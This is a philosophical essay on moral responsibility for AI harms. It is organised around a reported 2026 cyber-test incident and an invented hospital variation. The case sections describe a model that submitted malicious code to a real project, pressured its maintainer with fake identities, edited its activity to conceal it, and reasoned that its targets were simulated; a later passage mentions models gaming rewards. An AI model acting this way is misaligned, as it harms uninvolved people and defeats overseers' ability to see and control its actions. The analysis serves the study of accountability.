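# Moral responsibility for what advanced AI does: developers, AI systems and society

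## What moral responsibility requires, and a case to test it on

Being morally responsible for something means being related to it in a way that makes it fitting for others to demand that you answer for it, or to praise or blame you for it. Philosophers developed most of their ideas about moral responsibility with adult humans in mind, usually acting alone, and advanced AI systems fit that picture badly. A company trains the system, another organisation may deploy it, somebody gives it a task, and the system then takes hundreds of steps that none of these people chose or watched. If one of those steps hurts someone, the blame could fall on the people who built the system, the system itself, the society that allowed it, several of these at once, or no one, and each of these answers has serious defenders.

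### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks. The models had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and 43 of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, iTnews described the model as available only by invitation.

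Most runs went as planned, but in ten, models acted on the live internet in ways that went beyond the task. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project had no connection with the test, and the maintainer was a real person. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

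AISI had chosen to leave internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms both settings and adds that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that faulty instructions had told the model the intended route was off limits, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

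Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone or told them not to. AISI explained that instructions not to deceive had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) described alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it.

It is harder to establish what the model thought it was doing. In August AISI could not say when, if ever, the model had registered that its targets were real. By October the institute knew more. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model had called the people it was targeting simulated and tended to support this with bad arguments. For example, it would point to a project file written for an AI coding assistant and infer that the maintainer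 must be an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The bad arguments all favoured carrying on, which led the investigators to speak of "motivated reasoning". In replays of the incident, the model often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, it answered that a real person would be harmed.

Three roles recur in cases like this. The developer trains the AI system, the deployer puts it to work or offers it to others, and the user gives it tasks. In ordinary commerce, these might be an AI company, a bank that builds a customer-service agent on the company's model, and a customer with a question about a mortgage. In the July test, Anthropic was the developer and AISI was both deployer and user. The roles were still not completely separate, because AISI could switch off the classifiers only as a trusted testing partner of the companies that had made them.

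### An invented variation

Since AISI found no harm, the real case gives nobody any injuries to answer for. The following version does, and it is invented.

Suppose the maintainer is short of time, sees several apparent contributors vouching for the change, and accepts it. The next release carries the malicious code to everyone who uses the software, including a regional hospital whose pharmacy system depends on it. The system fails overnight. Staff switch to paper, and some doses are late and others wrong. Eleven patients become seriously ill, and two of them die. Everything before the maintainer's decision is the same as in July, including the training, the test settings, the faulty instructions and the model's claim that the maintainer was simulated.

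The hospital is fictional, but the maintainer's mistake is plausible. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic, AISI and Mythos 5 did the same things in both versions before that decision. The pair is therefore a case of moral luck, which Thomas Nagel illustrated in *Moral Luck* (1979) with two careless drivers. Both take the same risk, but a child steps into the road in front of only one. Most people blame the unlucky driver more, yet on reflection many of them also think that blame should depend on what a person could control, and neither driver controlled the child. One response is that both drivers deserve the same blame, though one is also responsible for a death. Another is to accept that outcomes add to blame. Anyone who would condemn AISI or Anthropic in the hospital case therefore needs to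 explain how much they would condemn them for July, when a stranger's caution prevented the worst.

### The several meanings of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he got drunk every night and lost the ship. He said that the storms were responsible. Doctors concluded that he was responsible for his actions, and the courts held him legally responsible. He was also morally responsible for the deaths.

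When the captain blames the storms, he is talking about causes. An agent or event is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, even if it deserves no blame, as a storm never does. In the hospital case, the causes include Anthropic's training, AISI's settings, the error in the instructions, the model's own actions, the maintainer's approval and the hospital's decision to rely on the software. If contributing to an outcome were enough for blame, the maintainer and the hospital would be as guilty as anyone. Moral responsibility requires something more, and most of the disagreement is about what that is.

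Legal responsibility concerns what a court can make someone do or suffer, and it only partly overlaps with moral responsibility. In many countries an employer must pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer hired and supervised well. Someone who promises to visit a dying friend and then doesn't bother to go has done a serious wrong for which no court will hold them responsible. So neither a court order to pay the hospital's patients nor a failed lawsuit would settle who, if anyone, was morally to blame.

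The captain's duty to his passengers was a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. A person can have such a duty without having done anything wrong, as a council does when it has to clear a fallen tree from a road. AISI took on several duties of this kind after July. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, what had happened, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Taking on such duties is not an admission of fault, but sometimes the same facts support both the duty and the admission. AISI came close to saying so when it wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier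 models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced.

Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) further divides moral responsibility for what has already happened into attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses their own aims and values, and so shows something about who they are. Accountability concerns what others may demand of a person and how they may treat someone who falls short. Watson separates the two for reasons of fairness. If a man who grew up among brutal people is cruel, we do him no injustice by seeing his cruelty, but making him suffer for it may be unfair if he never had a decent chance to become otherwise.

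David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), put a third notion, answerability, between Watson's two. An agent is answerable for an act when others can rightly ask for the reasons behind it and expect a justification. Shoemaker thinks attributability can exist without answerability. A mother may still love a son who has robbed her, and her love is part of her character, but she may have no reasons to give for it. Angela Smith replied, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: In Defense of a Unified Account* (2012), that there is only one notion, because attributing an attitude to someone in the morally relevant way already means treating them as answerable for it. The dispute matters in practice for AI systems because a system could show stable dispositions without being able to justify anything.

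Blameworthiness, which is part of accountability, means deserving blame. On most views it requires a fault, such as malice, recklessness or negligence, so a person can be answerable for something without being blameworthy. For example, a colleague who misses an important meeting owes an explanation, but is not to blame if they missed it because their daughter was in hospital.

Both organisations gave explanations after July. Anthropic's focused mainly on testing at first, and later on its own model. Its first statement, which Axios quoted in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to test capable AI agents safely. By October, as Constantin reported, the company was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI also shared the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that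 evaluates AI systems, so that METR could check the account. Answerable organisations behave this way, but whether either deserves blame depends on two conditions that go back to Aristotle.

### The control condition

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts, and that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. An act is forced when its origin lies outside the agent, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries somebody off. Aristotle counts acts done under pressure as closer to voluntary than to involuntary. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm would never choose to do that in calm weather, but he does choose it.

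The modern control condition requires that an agent had suitable control over the act or outcome. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential recent account of what "suitable" means in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suitable control does not, in their view, require the ability to do otherwise. For example, a learner driver in a car with dual controls turns right because she wants to. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried anything else, but he never touches the wheel. She could not have made the car go left, so she lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control. But she steers the car herself, which they call guidance control, and they argue that this is all the control responsibility requires. Philosophers who think responsibility requires a real power to do otherwise reject this view, and the disagreement is part of the larger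 debate about free will.

Guidance control has two parts. The process that produces the act has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the agent's own.

Fischer and Ravizza require more of a process in recognising reasons than in acting on them. It must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral ones. But it need only act on them to the extent that, in some possible situation, it would meet a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza made the second requirement weak on purpose, because a weak-willed person who knows what she should do and doesn't do it is still to blame. Alfred Mele objected in *Reactive Attitudes, Reactivity, and Omissions* (2000) that they had made it too weak. His example is a man with such severe agoraphobia that he won't leave the house even for his daughter's wedding next door, though he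 would run out if the house caught fire. The man can react to one reason, but that hardly shows that he was in control of missing the wedding.

The ownership requirement deals with manipulation. If a hypnotist installed someone's desires last night, that person may respond to reasons very well, but we'd still hesitate to call the resulting acts his. Fischer and Ravizza say that people come to own their way of deciding over time by seeing themselves as the source of what they do, accepting that others may fairly react to them with gratitude or resentment, and basing both beliefs on evidence.

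In the hospital case, control is spread across people and time. Anthropic shaped the model's dispositions before the test began but did not control it during the run. AISI could stop the runs at any time, and did so within an hour of its first alert, but it had no monitoring designed to watch them in real time. Mythos 5 produced each step. How much any of this counts toward responsibility depends partly on what Fischer and Ravizza call tracing, which lets an agent be responsible for something outside its control because of an earlier choice that was within its control. The standard example goes back to Aristotle, who held that a drunk man is to blame for what he does when drunk because it was up to him not to get drunk.

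### The knowledge condition

Aristotle's other ground for calling an act involuntary is ignorance. Ignorance of particulars, such as who the other person is or what one is holding, can excuse an act. His examples include mistaking one's son for an enemy and killing somebody with a drink meant to save him. For Aristotle, not knowing that cruelty is wrong is no defence and is part of what makes someone bad.

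The knowledge condition, in its usual modern form, requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what the act might bring about. Suppose a host serves a dish containing peanuts to a guest with a severe peanut allergy. If the guest never mentioned the allergy, the host has done something terrible but is not to blame. If the guest mentioned it last week and the host forgot, most people would blame the host, even though she knew no more when she served the dish than in the first case.

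Philosophers disagree about when someone "should have known." Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that ignorance excuses unless the agent is to blame for being ignorant, and that this blame must trace back to a moment when the agent knowingly did wrong. Such moments are hard to find, so on Rosen's view we are rarely entitled to be confident that anyone deserves blame. William FitzPatrick replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that no such moment is necessary. It can be enough that the person could reasonably have been expected to find out, and failed to through laziness, arrogance or a similar vice.

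Rosen's and FitzPatrick's accounts set different conditions for blaming AISI for the judgement it admits was out of date. Rosen's would require that someone there saw that a review was overdue and knowingly neglected it, and nothing AISI has published describes such a person. FitzPatrick's would require only that a competent testing body could reasonably have been expected to look again, and that AISI failed to because of some fault in how it worked.

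A further question is how specific the foresight must be. AISI knew Mythos 5 might be dangerous in some way, which was why it was testing the model, but it says it did not anticipate that a model would use its internet access against real people. However, iTnews reported that AISI later compared its incident to a security disclosure the AI developer OpenAI had made on 21 July. The actions in AISI's test began four days later, on 25 July. That left little time to redesign the test, though perhaps enough to postpone it. A judgement about what AISI should have known has to take a view on whether that was enough time to act.

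### Excuse and exemption

Most current thinking about how people escape blame comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson started from ordinary resentment. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent it only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson noticed that resentment can give way for two different reasons. "He didn't see you" and "somebody pushed him" mean that the man did not fail to show consideration this time, though we still expect it from him. "He's only a child" means that we don't expect it from him, either for now or permanently.

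The first sort of plea is an excuse, which clears a responsible agent of blame for one act. The second is an exemption, a claim that the being is not a responsible agent at all. R. Jay Wallace argued in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that exempt beings lack the ability to grasp moral reasons or to govern their behaviour by them. Beings that can do both are moral agents. Ordinary adults qualify, infants and cats don't, and philosophers dispute whether a company or a government institute can qualify separately from the people who work there.

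Excuses and exemptions need different evidence. Anthropic could offer an excuse by showing that it took every reasonable care in training, and AISI by showing that no sensible tester would have foreseen the behaviour. If every responsible agent involved had a good excuse and the model were exempt, no one would be to blame for the harm to the patients, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Mythos 5's excuse would have to be that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The poor quality of its arguments would then count against it, as it would against a person who believed whatever was convenient. If Mythos 5 were exempt, those arguments would be irrelevant to its blame, just as a two-year-old who hurts a cat isn't blamed for having poor grounds for thinking the cat enjoyed it.

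## The view that no one is responsible

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this view in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. It concerns machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
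2. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator answers for what happens when the machine works as described, and the maker answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so no manual can describe in advance everything it will do.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control.
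5. So some harms have no one to answer for them.

The manual does not have to be written down. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down a house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

In one of Matthias's examples, software that learns from passenger traffic runs a group of lifts in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards to stop. It learns by trial and error, so it will make errors even if it is well built. Suppose it strands an executive for half an hour, and his absence from a meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the software had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

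Matthias anticipated the objection that makers can predict such machines statistically. He replied that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible when one occurs. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept the responsibility gap. He thought giving them up was unrealistic because he believed no simpler program could do jobs like running the lifts in a ninety-floor building or diagnosing cancer where there is no pathologist.

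### War crimes and the wish to punish

The argument also works only if the machine itself is not responsible. Matthias assumed this, but Robert Sparrow argued for it in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and there was no mix-up in its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who acted on those reasons would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

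The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience will also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanding officers, who seem better candidates, already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks they can't answer in the same way for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because their orders influence what it does without determining it. As for punishing the machine, he argues that it would have to suffer, and in such a way that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition.

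Autonomous weapons would then resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves. Matthias expected society to keep its learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not use these weapons. He argues that we treat people killed in a war like vermin if nobody can be held responsible for their deaths. Holding the officer responsible anyway would provide someone to answer for the deaths, but it would be unfair to the officer.

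Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. It can settle who has to give an explanation, but it can't change what an officer controlled, and Sparrow's objection was that she might deserve no blame for something she didn't control.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish but often find no proper target, because the robot lacks the necessary moral capacities and its makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. Compensation is easier to arrange, since the law can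 make companies pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund, but compensating victims doesn't give people a guilty person to punish.

Danaher concedes that nobody who deserves punishment escapes it in such a case. He worries that frustrated people may turn a programmer into a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. He points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, fines on the banks didn't satisfy a public that wanted individual bankers to suffer.

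### Four kinds of gap

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher were mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also undermine other kinds of responsibility, and they separate four gaps:

- **Culpability:** a harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it. An automated car has an avoidable crash, but the driver, the carmaker, the software company and the licensing agency each have a legitimate excuse.
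- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions to each other. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis can't tell her patient why she reached it.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain their decisions to citizens. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it made mistakes the contractors were unable or unwilling to give the reasons.
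- **Active responsibility:** people who should be preventing harm don't see that as their job, or can't do it. A technology manager sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is someone else's business.

The doctor and the officials have a problem with answerability, and the manager is neglecting a forward-looking responsibility. Both problems can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think even the culpability gap is older than AI, because large bureaucracies have long had the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people contributed to an outcome.

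A case can have one of these gaps without the others. After the July incident, for example, the model's reasoning was only partly understood, but AISI and Anthropic were willing to answer questions. If the invented hospital case has a gap, it is mainly a gap in culpability, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that kind.

### Is unpredictability a loss of control?

Nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this executive on this particular morning, but someone may still have controlled the danger. We blame a man who leaves a bonfire burning on a windy night even though he can't say whose shed will catch fire. Oimann and Tollon report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Johannes Himmelreich makes this point about Sparrow's commander. She may not control the particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but she controls the risk of it, and that is enough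 for others to hold her responsible.

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in such gaps. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict. She sends it out without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took proper care and meant no harm. Königs thinks believers in the gap have not said which human conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is excused when the machine is autonomous.

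Matthias's article suggests that the maker's excuse depends on the need for the machine as well as on its unpredictability. An engineer who installed ordinary lifts without knowing how they would behave would be negligent. Matthias excuses the maker of the learning lifts partly because nothing more predictable would do the job. He allows in a footnote that the maker might be to blame for selling them without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. If ordinary lifts would have served the building well, the maker chose to impose an unnecessary risk and can be blamed for that. If they wouldn't have, and the maker was careful, the result begins to look like an ordinary accident.

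Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept the view that no one is responsible. Society tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions, and they say it can tolerate the same from AI, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care with a bridge, but are still arguing about what it means for AI. Engineers who set the standard themselves may honestly conclude that they always met it. Courts in English-speaking countries had a similar difficulty with doctors, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a trend away from relying only on professional opinion in medical negligence cases.

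Defenders of the gap have a better reply to the bridge comparison, which is that a bridge doesn't act for reasons. Himmelreich is sceptical that gaps occur, but his definition of them, which Königs quotes, captures this difference. On that definition, there is a gap when a very simple agent does something nobody is responsible for, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible. That separates the bombing of the surrendering soldiers from a bridge collapse. Königs objects that the test depends on which human we imagine, since some would have an excuse. The objection has little force against Sparrow, who stipulates that the aircraft fully understood the situation. It has more force in the hospital case, where a human who shared the model's belief about the maintainer might have at least a weak excuse.

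### Is there really anything missing?

"No one is responsible" sometimes only means that no one has yet found out who is. Before investigators studied Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, any judgement about its conduct would have been partly guesswork. Better records can solve that problem. Matthias made the stronger claim that nobody would meet the conditions for responsibility even if we knew every fact.

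Daniel Tigard argues that such a gap is an illusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument. Either we can trace the harm to a responsible human, in which case there is no gap, or we can't, in which case nobody is a fitting target of blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. Maximilian Kiener even claims that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

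Tigard's argument shows that we shouldn't blame someone merely because we want someone to blame, but it doesn't show that nothing has been lost. If a bank replaces a loan officer with a machine, a customer who could once have complained about the officer's prejudice may have no one to complain about. This is a real change in the customer's position even if no one is guilty, though whether to call it a gap is partly a matter of terminology.

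Some of the disagreement comes from an older dispute about responsibility in general. On one view, people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, and blame is appropriate only if it reflects those capacities. The other view, which comes from Strawson, is that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believed in the responsibility gap and took the second view. That makes sense, because practices can adapt to new cases, and Tigard emphasises how flexible they already are. But practices can also be wrong. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, the children wouldn't become blameworthy. Strawson's followers usually reply that blame must also be fitting, but then they have to explain what would make it fitting to blame a developer for something she couldn't control.

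### Would a gap be bad?

Königs thinks that even if responsibility gaps exist, we needn't worry much about them. Marc Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That is a reasonable point about the word "gap", but Königs could drop the word and still hold that blameless harms are tolerable.

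By 2022 Danaher had gone further, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Whatever she does, she fails someone, and she may feel guilty for years. She could pass the choice to a colleague, but then the colleague would bear the burden. A machine could make the choice without suffering over it, but this would bring relief only if nobody then held the doctor responsible for the outcome. Danaher restricts his argument to systems that we have good grounds to trust and to tragic choices like this one, where no option satisfies every serious obligation.

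Ezio Di Nucci denies that responsibility can be handed over in this way. He argues that if hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they tell a machine to divide it. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can itself be blameless, and that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices anyway. The second answer is more convincing, but it makes the machine less important, because if the doctor did nothing wrong in choosing between her patients, we can stop blaming her without giving the choice to a machine.

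Danaher also admits that companies might exploit the idea. One of his examples is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when it denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories. His defence would not cover the hospital case, because nobody faced a tragic choice when Mythos 5 wrote malicious code.

Other philosophers doubt that anyone ever deserves blame in the sense that Matthias and Sparrow assume. Gogoshin (2024) draws on this scepticism in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepting that AI leads to responsibility gaps but denying that they are new or make matters worse. Gogoshin argues that blame and punishment often do harm, and that society can pursue justice and encourage responsible behaviour without them. If the sceptics are right, the drunk driver and the negligent engineer don't deserve to suffer for what they did either, and AI poses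 no special problem. But blame also gives people a reason to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can regularly escape blame will put less effort into safety, so anyone who wants to abandon it has to show that something else would give people a reason to be careful.

### How far the argument reaches today

Matthias's lifts kept changing after installation, but most of today's language models don't change in the same way. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before release, and the model then adapts only to the material it processes during a task. The step about learning in use therefore doesn't apply quite as he stated it. However, Matthias also observed that nobody can directly read what a neural network has or hasn't learned, so people have to infer it from tests. Researchers now have better tools for looking inside models, but they still depend heavily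 on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

Monitoring weakens the argument more than testing does. Matthias believed supervision was impossible when a machine was too fast for its operator, knew more than its operator, or acted where its creator couldn't see it. An operator who can watch an agent and stop it has some control over how far a mistake goes, even if she couldn't have predicted it. AISI was able to stop the model in July, but without live monitoring it did so only after the model had approached a real person. An agent that disguises its activity, as Mythos 5 did, weakens its supervisor's control further.

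Experience also removes the excuse of ignorance. Before the summer of 2026, a testing body could perhaps have said that it had no reason to expect a model to invent identities and pressure a stranger, but it can't say so now. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The same reasoning applies to anyone who gives a powerful agent open internet access after reading AISI's report.

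There would be a complete gap in the hospital case only if AISI, among others, had taken reasonable care, which is doubtful because it admitted that its judgement about risk was out of date. A partial gap is more plausible. Danaher points out that even when a machine's creators deserve some blame, it may be far too weak to match the harm, especially once it is divided among a large team. In the hospital case, the blame for two deaths might fall only on a few people who were slow to review a test setting. People who think blame should match the harm will see a gap here, while those who think it should match the fault will say that a small lapse deserves modest blame, however badly things turned out.

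## The view that developers are responsible

People who hold developers responsible look at decisions made before the harm, whereas Matthias looked for someone who controlled the lifts on the morning they stranded the executive, and found nobody. Before deploying a model, people at a company decide what to train it for, how to test it and who may use it. They have time to think and could decide otherwise. If the model later does something nobody can stop, they still put it in a position to do so.

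### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

This way of reasoning is called tracing, and its standard example is the drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. His responsibility for the collision traces back to his drinking, which he could control. To be responsible, he must also have been able to foresee that drinking might lead to his driving home and hitting someone, and he could, because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to drivers.

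*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives an example closer to the situation of an AI company. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She didn't cause the seizure or know it would come that day, but she knew she might have one, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and still drove.

Porter (2021) points out in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that people can be responsible for a loss of control either because they caused it, as Dan did by drinking, or because they went ahead knowing they might lose control, as the driver with epilepsy did. Developers do both when they decide how much a system will do without supervision or explicit instructions and then set it going.

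Developers' control differs from stage to stage. Training gives them the most influence over what a model is like, but the influence is indirect. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it passes a test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable models get better at gaming these rewards, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Engineers don't choose that behaviour, but they do choose the reward and decide whether to continue once they see what it produces. They learn how the model behaves by testing it in situations they select. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after release, but a company that publishes the model for anyone to download can't, so release is its last chance to refuse.

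Porter thinks that handing work to an autonomous system is a kind of delegation. Unlike a washing machine, which carries out instructions, an autonomous system replaces a person in a task that calls for judgement, and it does so with somebody's authority. Whoever delegates is therefore open to moral appraisal for what the system does, just as if they had done it personally. That covers the user who sets the task, the regulator who approves the system and the developer who sets its goals and tests it. Porter applies the principle even to harms that none of them foresaw, which goes well beyond Fischer and Tognazzini. Being open to appraisal is not yet being to blame, so the principle is less harsh than it sounds. In Porter's view, developers deserve blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose in using the system did not justify the risk to others. Either way, they have to answer for what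 happened, which Matthias's lift manufacturer was trying to avoid.

### How much a developer has to foresee

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem right for tracing fail the knowledge condition. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude when he tells some long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. Jeff is rude because at 15 he noticed that boys who behaved like jerks did well with girls, and he set out to become a jerk himself. Within a school year it was part of his character. Most of us blame the middle-aged Jeff. If he can no longer help how he behaves, we have to trace the blame back to what he did at 15, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those redundancies. So Vargas thinks we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

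Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how we describe it. At 15, he couldn't have foreseen that he would dismiss those particular people on that particular day, or probably that he would dismiss anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and that is enough. Similarly, people who get drunk don't know in advance exactly what they will do.

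In the hospital case, nobody at Anthropic could have foreseen that Mythos 5 would pick this maintainer and that two patients in this hospital would die, but anyone there could have foreseen that a powerful model might one day hurt somebody. If blame required foresight as specific as the first kind, hardly anyone would be to blame for an accident, while if the second kind were enough, ladder manufacturers would be to blame for every fall. Jeff's case suggests a better test, whether the harm came from the feature that made the earlier choice a bad one. Becoming a jerk is a bad idea because jerks treat people badly. Applied to Anthropic, the test is whether its staff could have foreseen that their training might produce a model that would attack and deceive outsiders to finish a task.

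Vargas considers changing the story so that the young Jeff thinks he is becoming cool and doesn't see the downside. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that this excuses Jeff, because the traits he thinks are cool will still lead him to treat people badly, and he should have expected that. Developers can make the same mistake. Engineers who reward a model for never giving up on a hard task may think they are teaching it persistence, but persistence can also include inventing more supporters to answer a sceptical maintainer.

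It is still debatable how much a boy, or a company in a new field, should have expected. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, accepts that redescribing the later conduct may work in some cases but doesn't think it removes the difficulty. Matt King goes further and denies that we need tracing at all. According to Flummer, in *In Defense of Tracing*, King holds that recklessness or negligence fully explains the driver's responsibility. On that view, Dan's fault was complete when he took the risk, and Anthropic's fault, if there was any, is the same in the July case as in the hospital case. Defenders of tracing can add that Anthropic would also be responsible for the deaths. On both views, responsibility requires that something was wrong with the earlier choice.

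### Negligence and recklessness

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) treats recklessness and negligence as two ways of showing too little concern for others. A reckless person knows about a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions, while a negligent person doesn't know about it but perhaps should. For example, a roofer who throws old tiles into the street is reckless if he sees people below and throws them anyway, and negligent if he never looks. If he has closed the pavement and somebody climbs over the barrier, he is probably neither.

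The same work concludes that developers have to test AI agents extensively before deployment, because agents are less predictable than most technology and a developer who hasn't tested one has skipped a basic precaution. Once the developer knows the agent's record, it can no longer plead ignorance, and the question becomes how much risk is acceptable. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging developers by what a prudent expert would do, where such an expert understands how models fail and acts on what the company learns from its own systems. By this standard, a company that sees its model lie to outsiders in a test and releases it without investigating has behaved worse than one whose reasonable tests didn't reveal the lying.

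### The Hand formula

Neither definition says how much care is enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, suggested comparing three quantities. B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Care is owed when

B < P × L.

Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that scholars dispute this as a definition of negligence. But it expresses the widely shared idea that people should take easy precautions against serious dangers.

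Suppose an AI company could prevent a $100 billion accident by spending $50 million on better containment and live monitoring.

| Chance of the accident (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | Is it negligent to save the $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |

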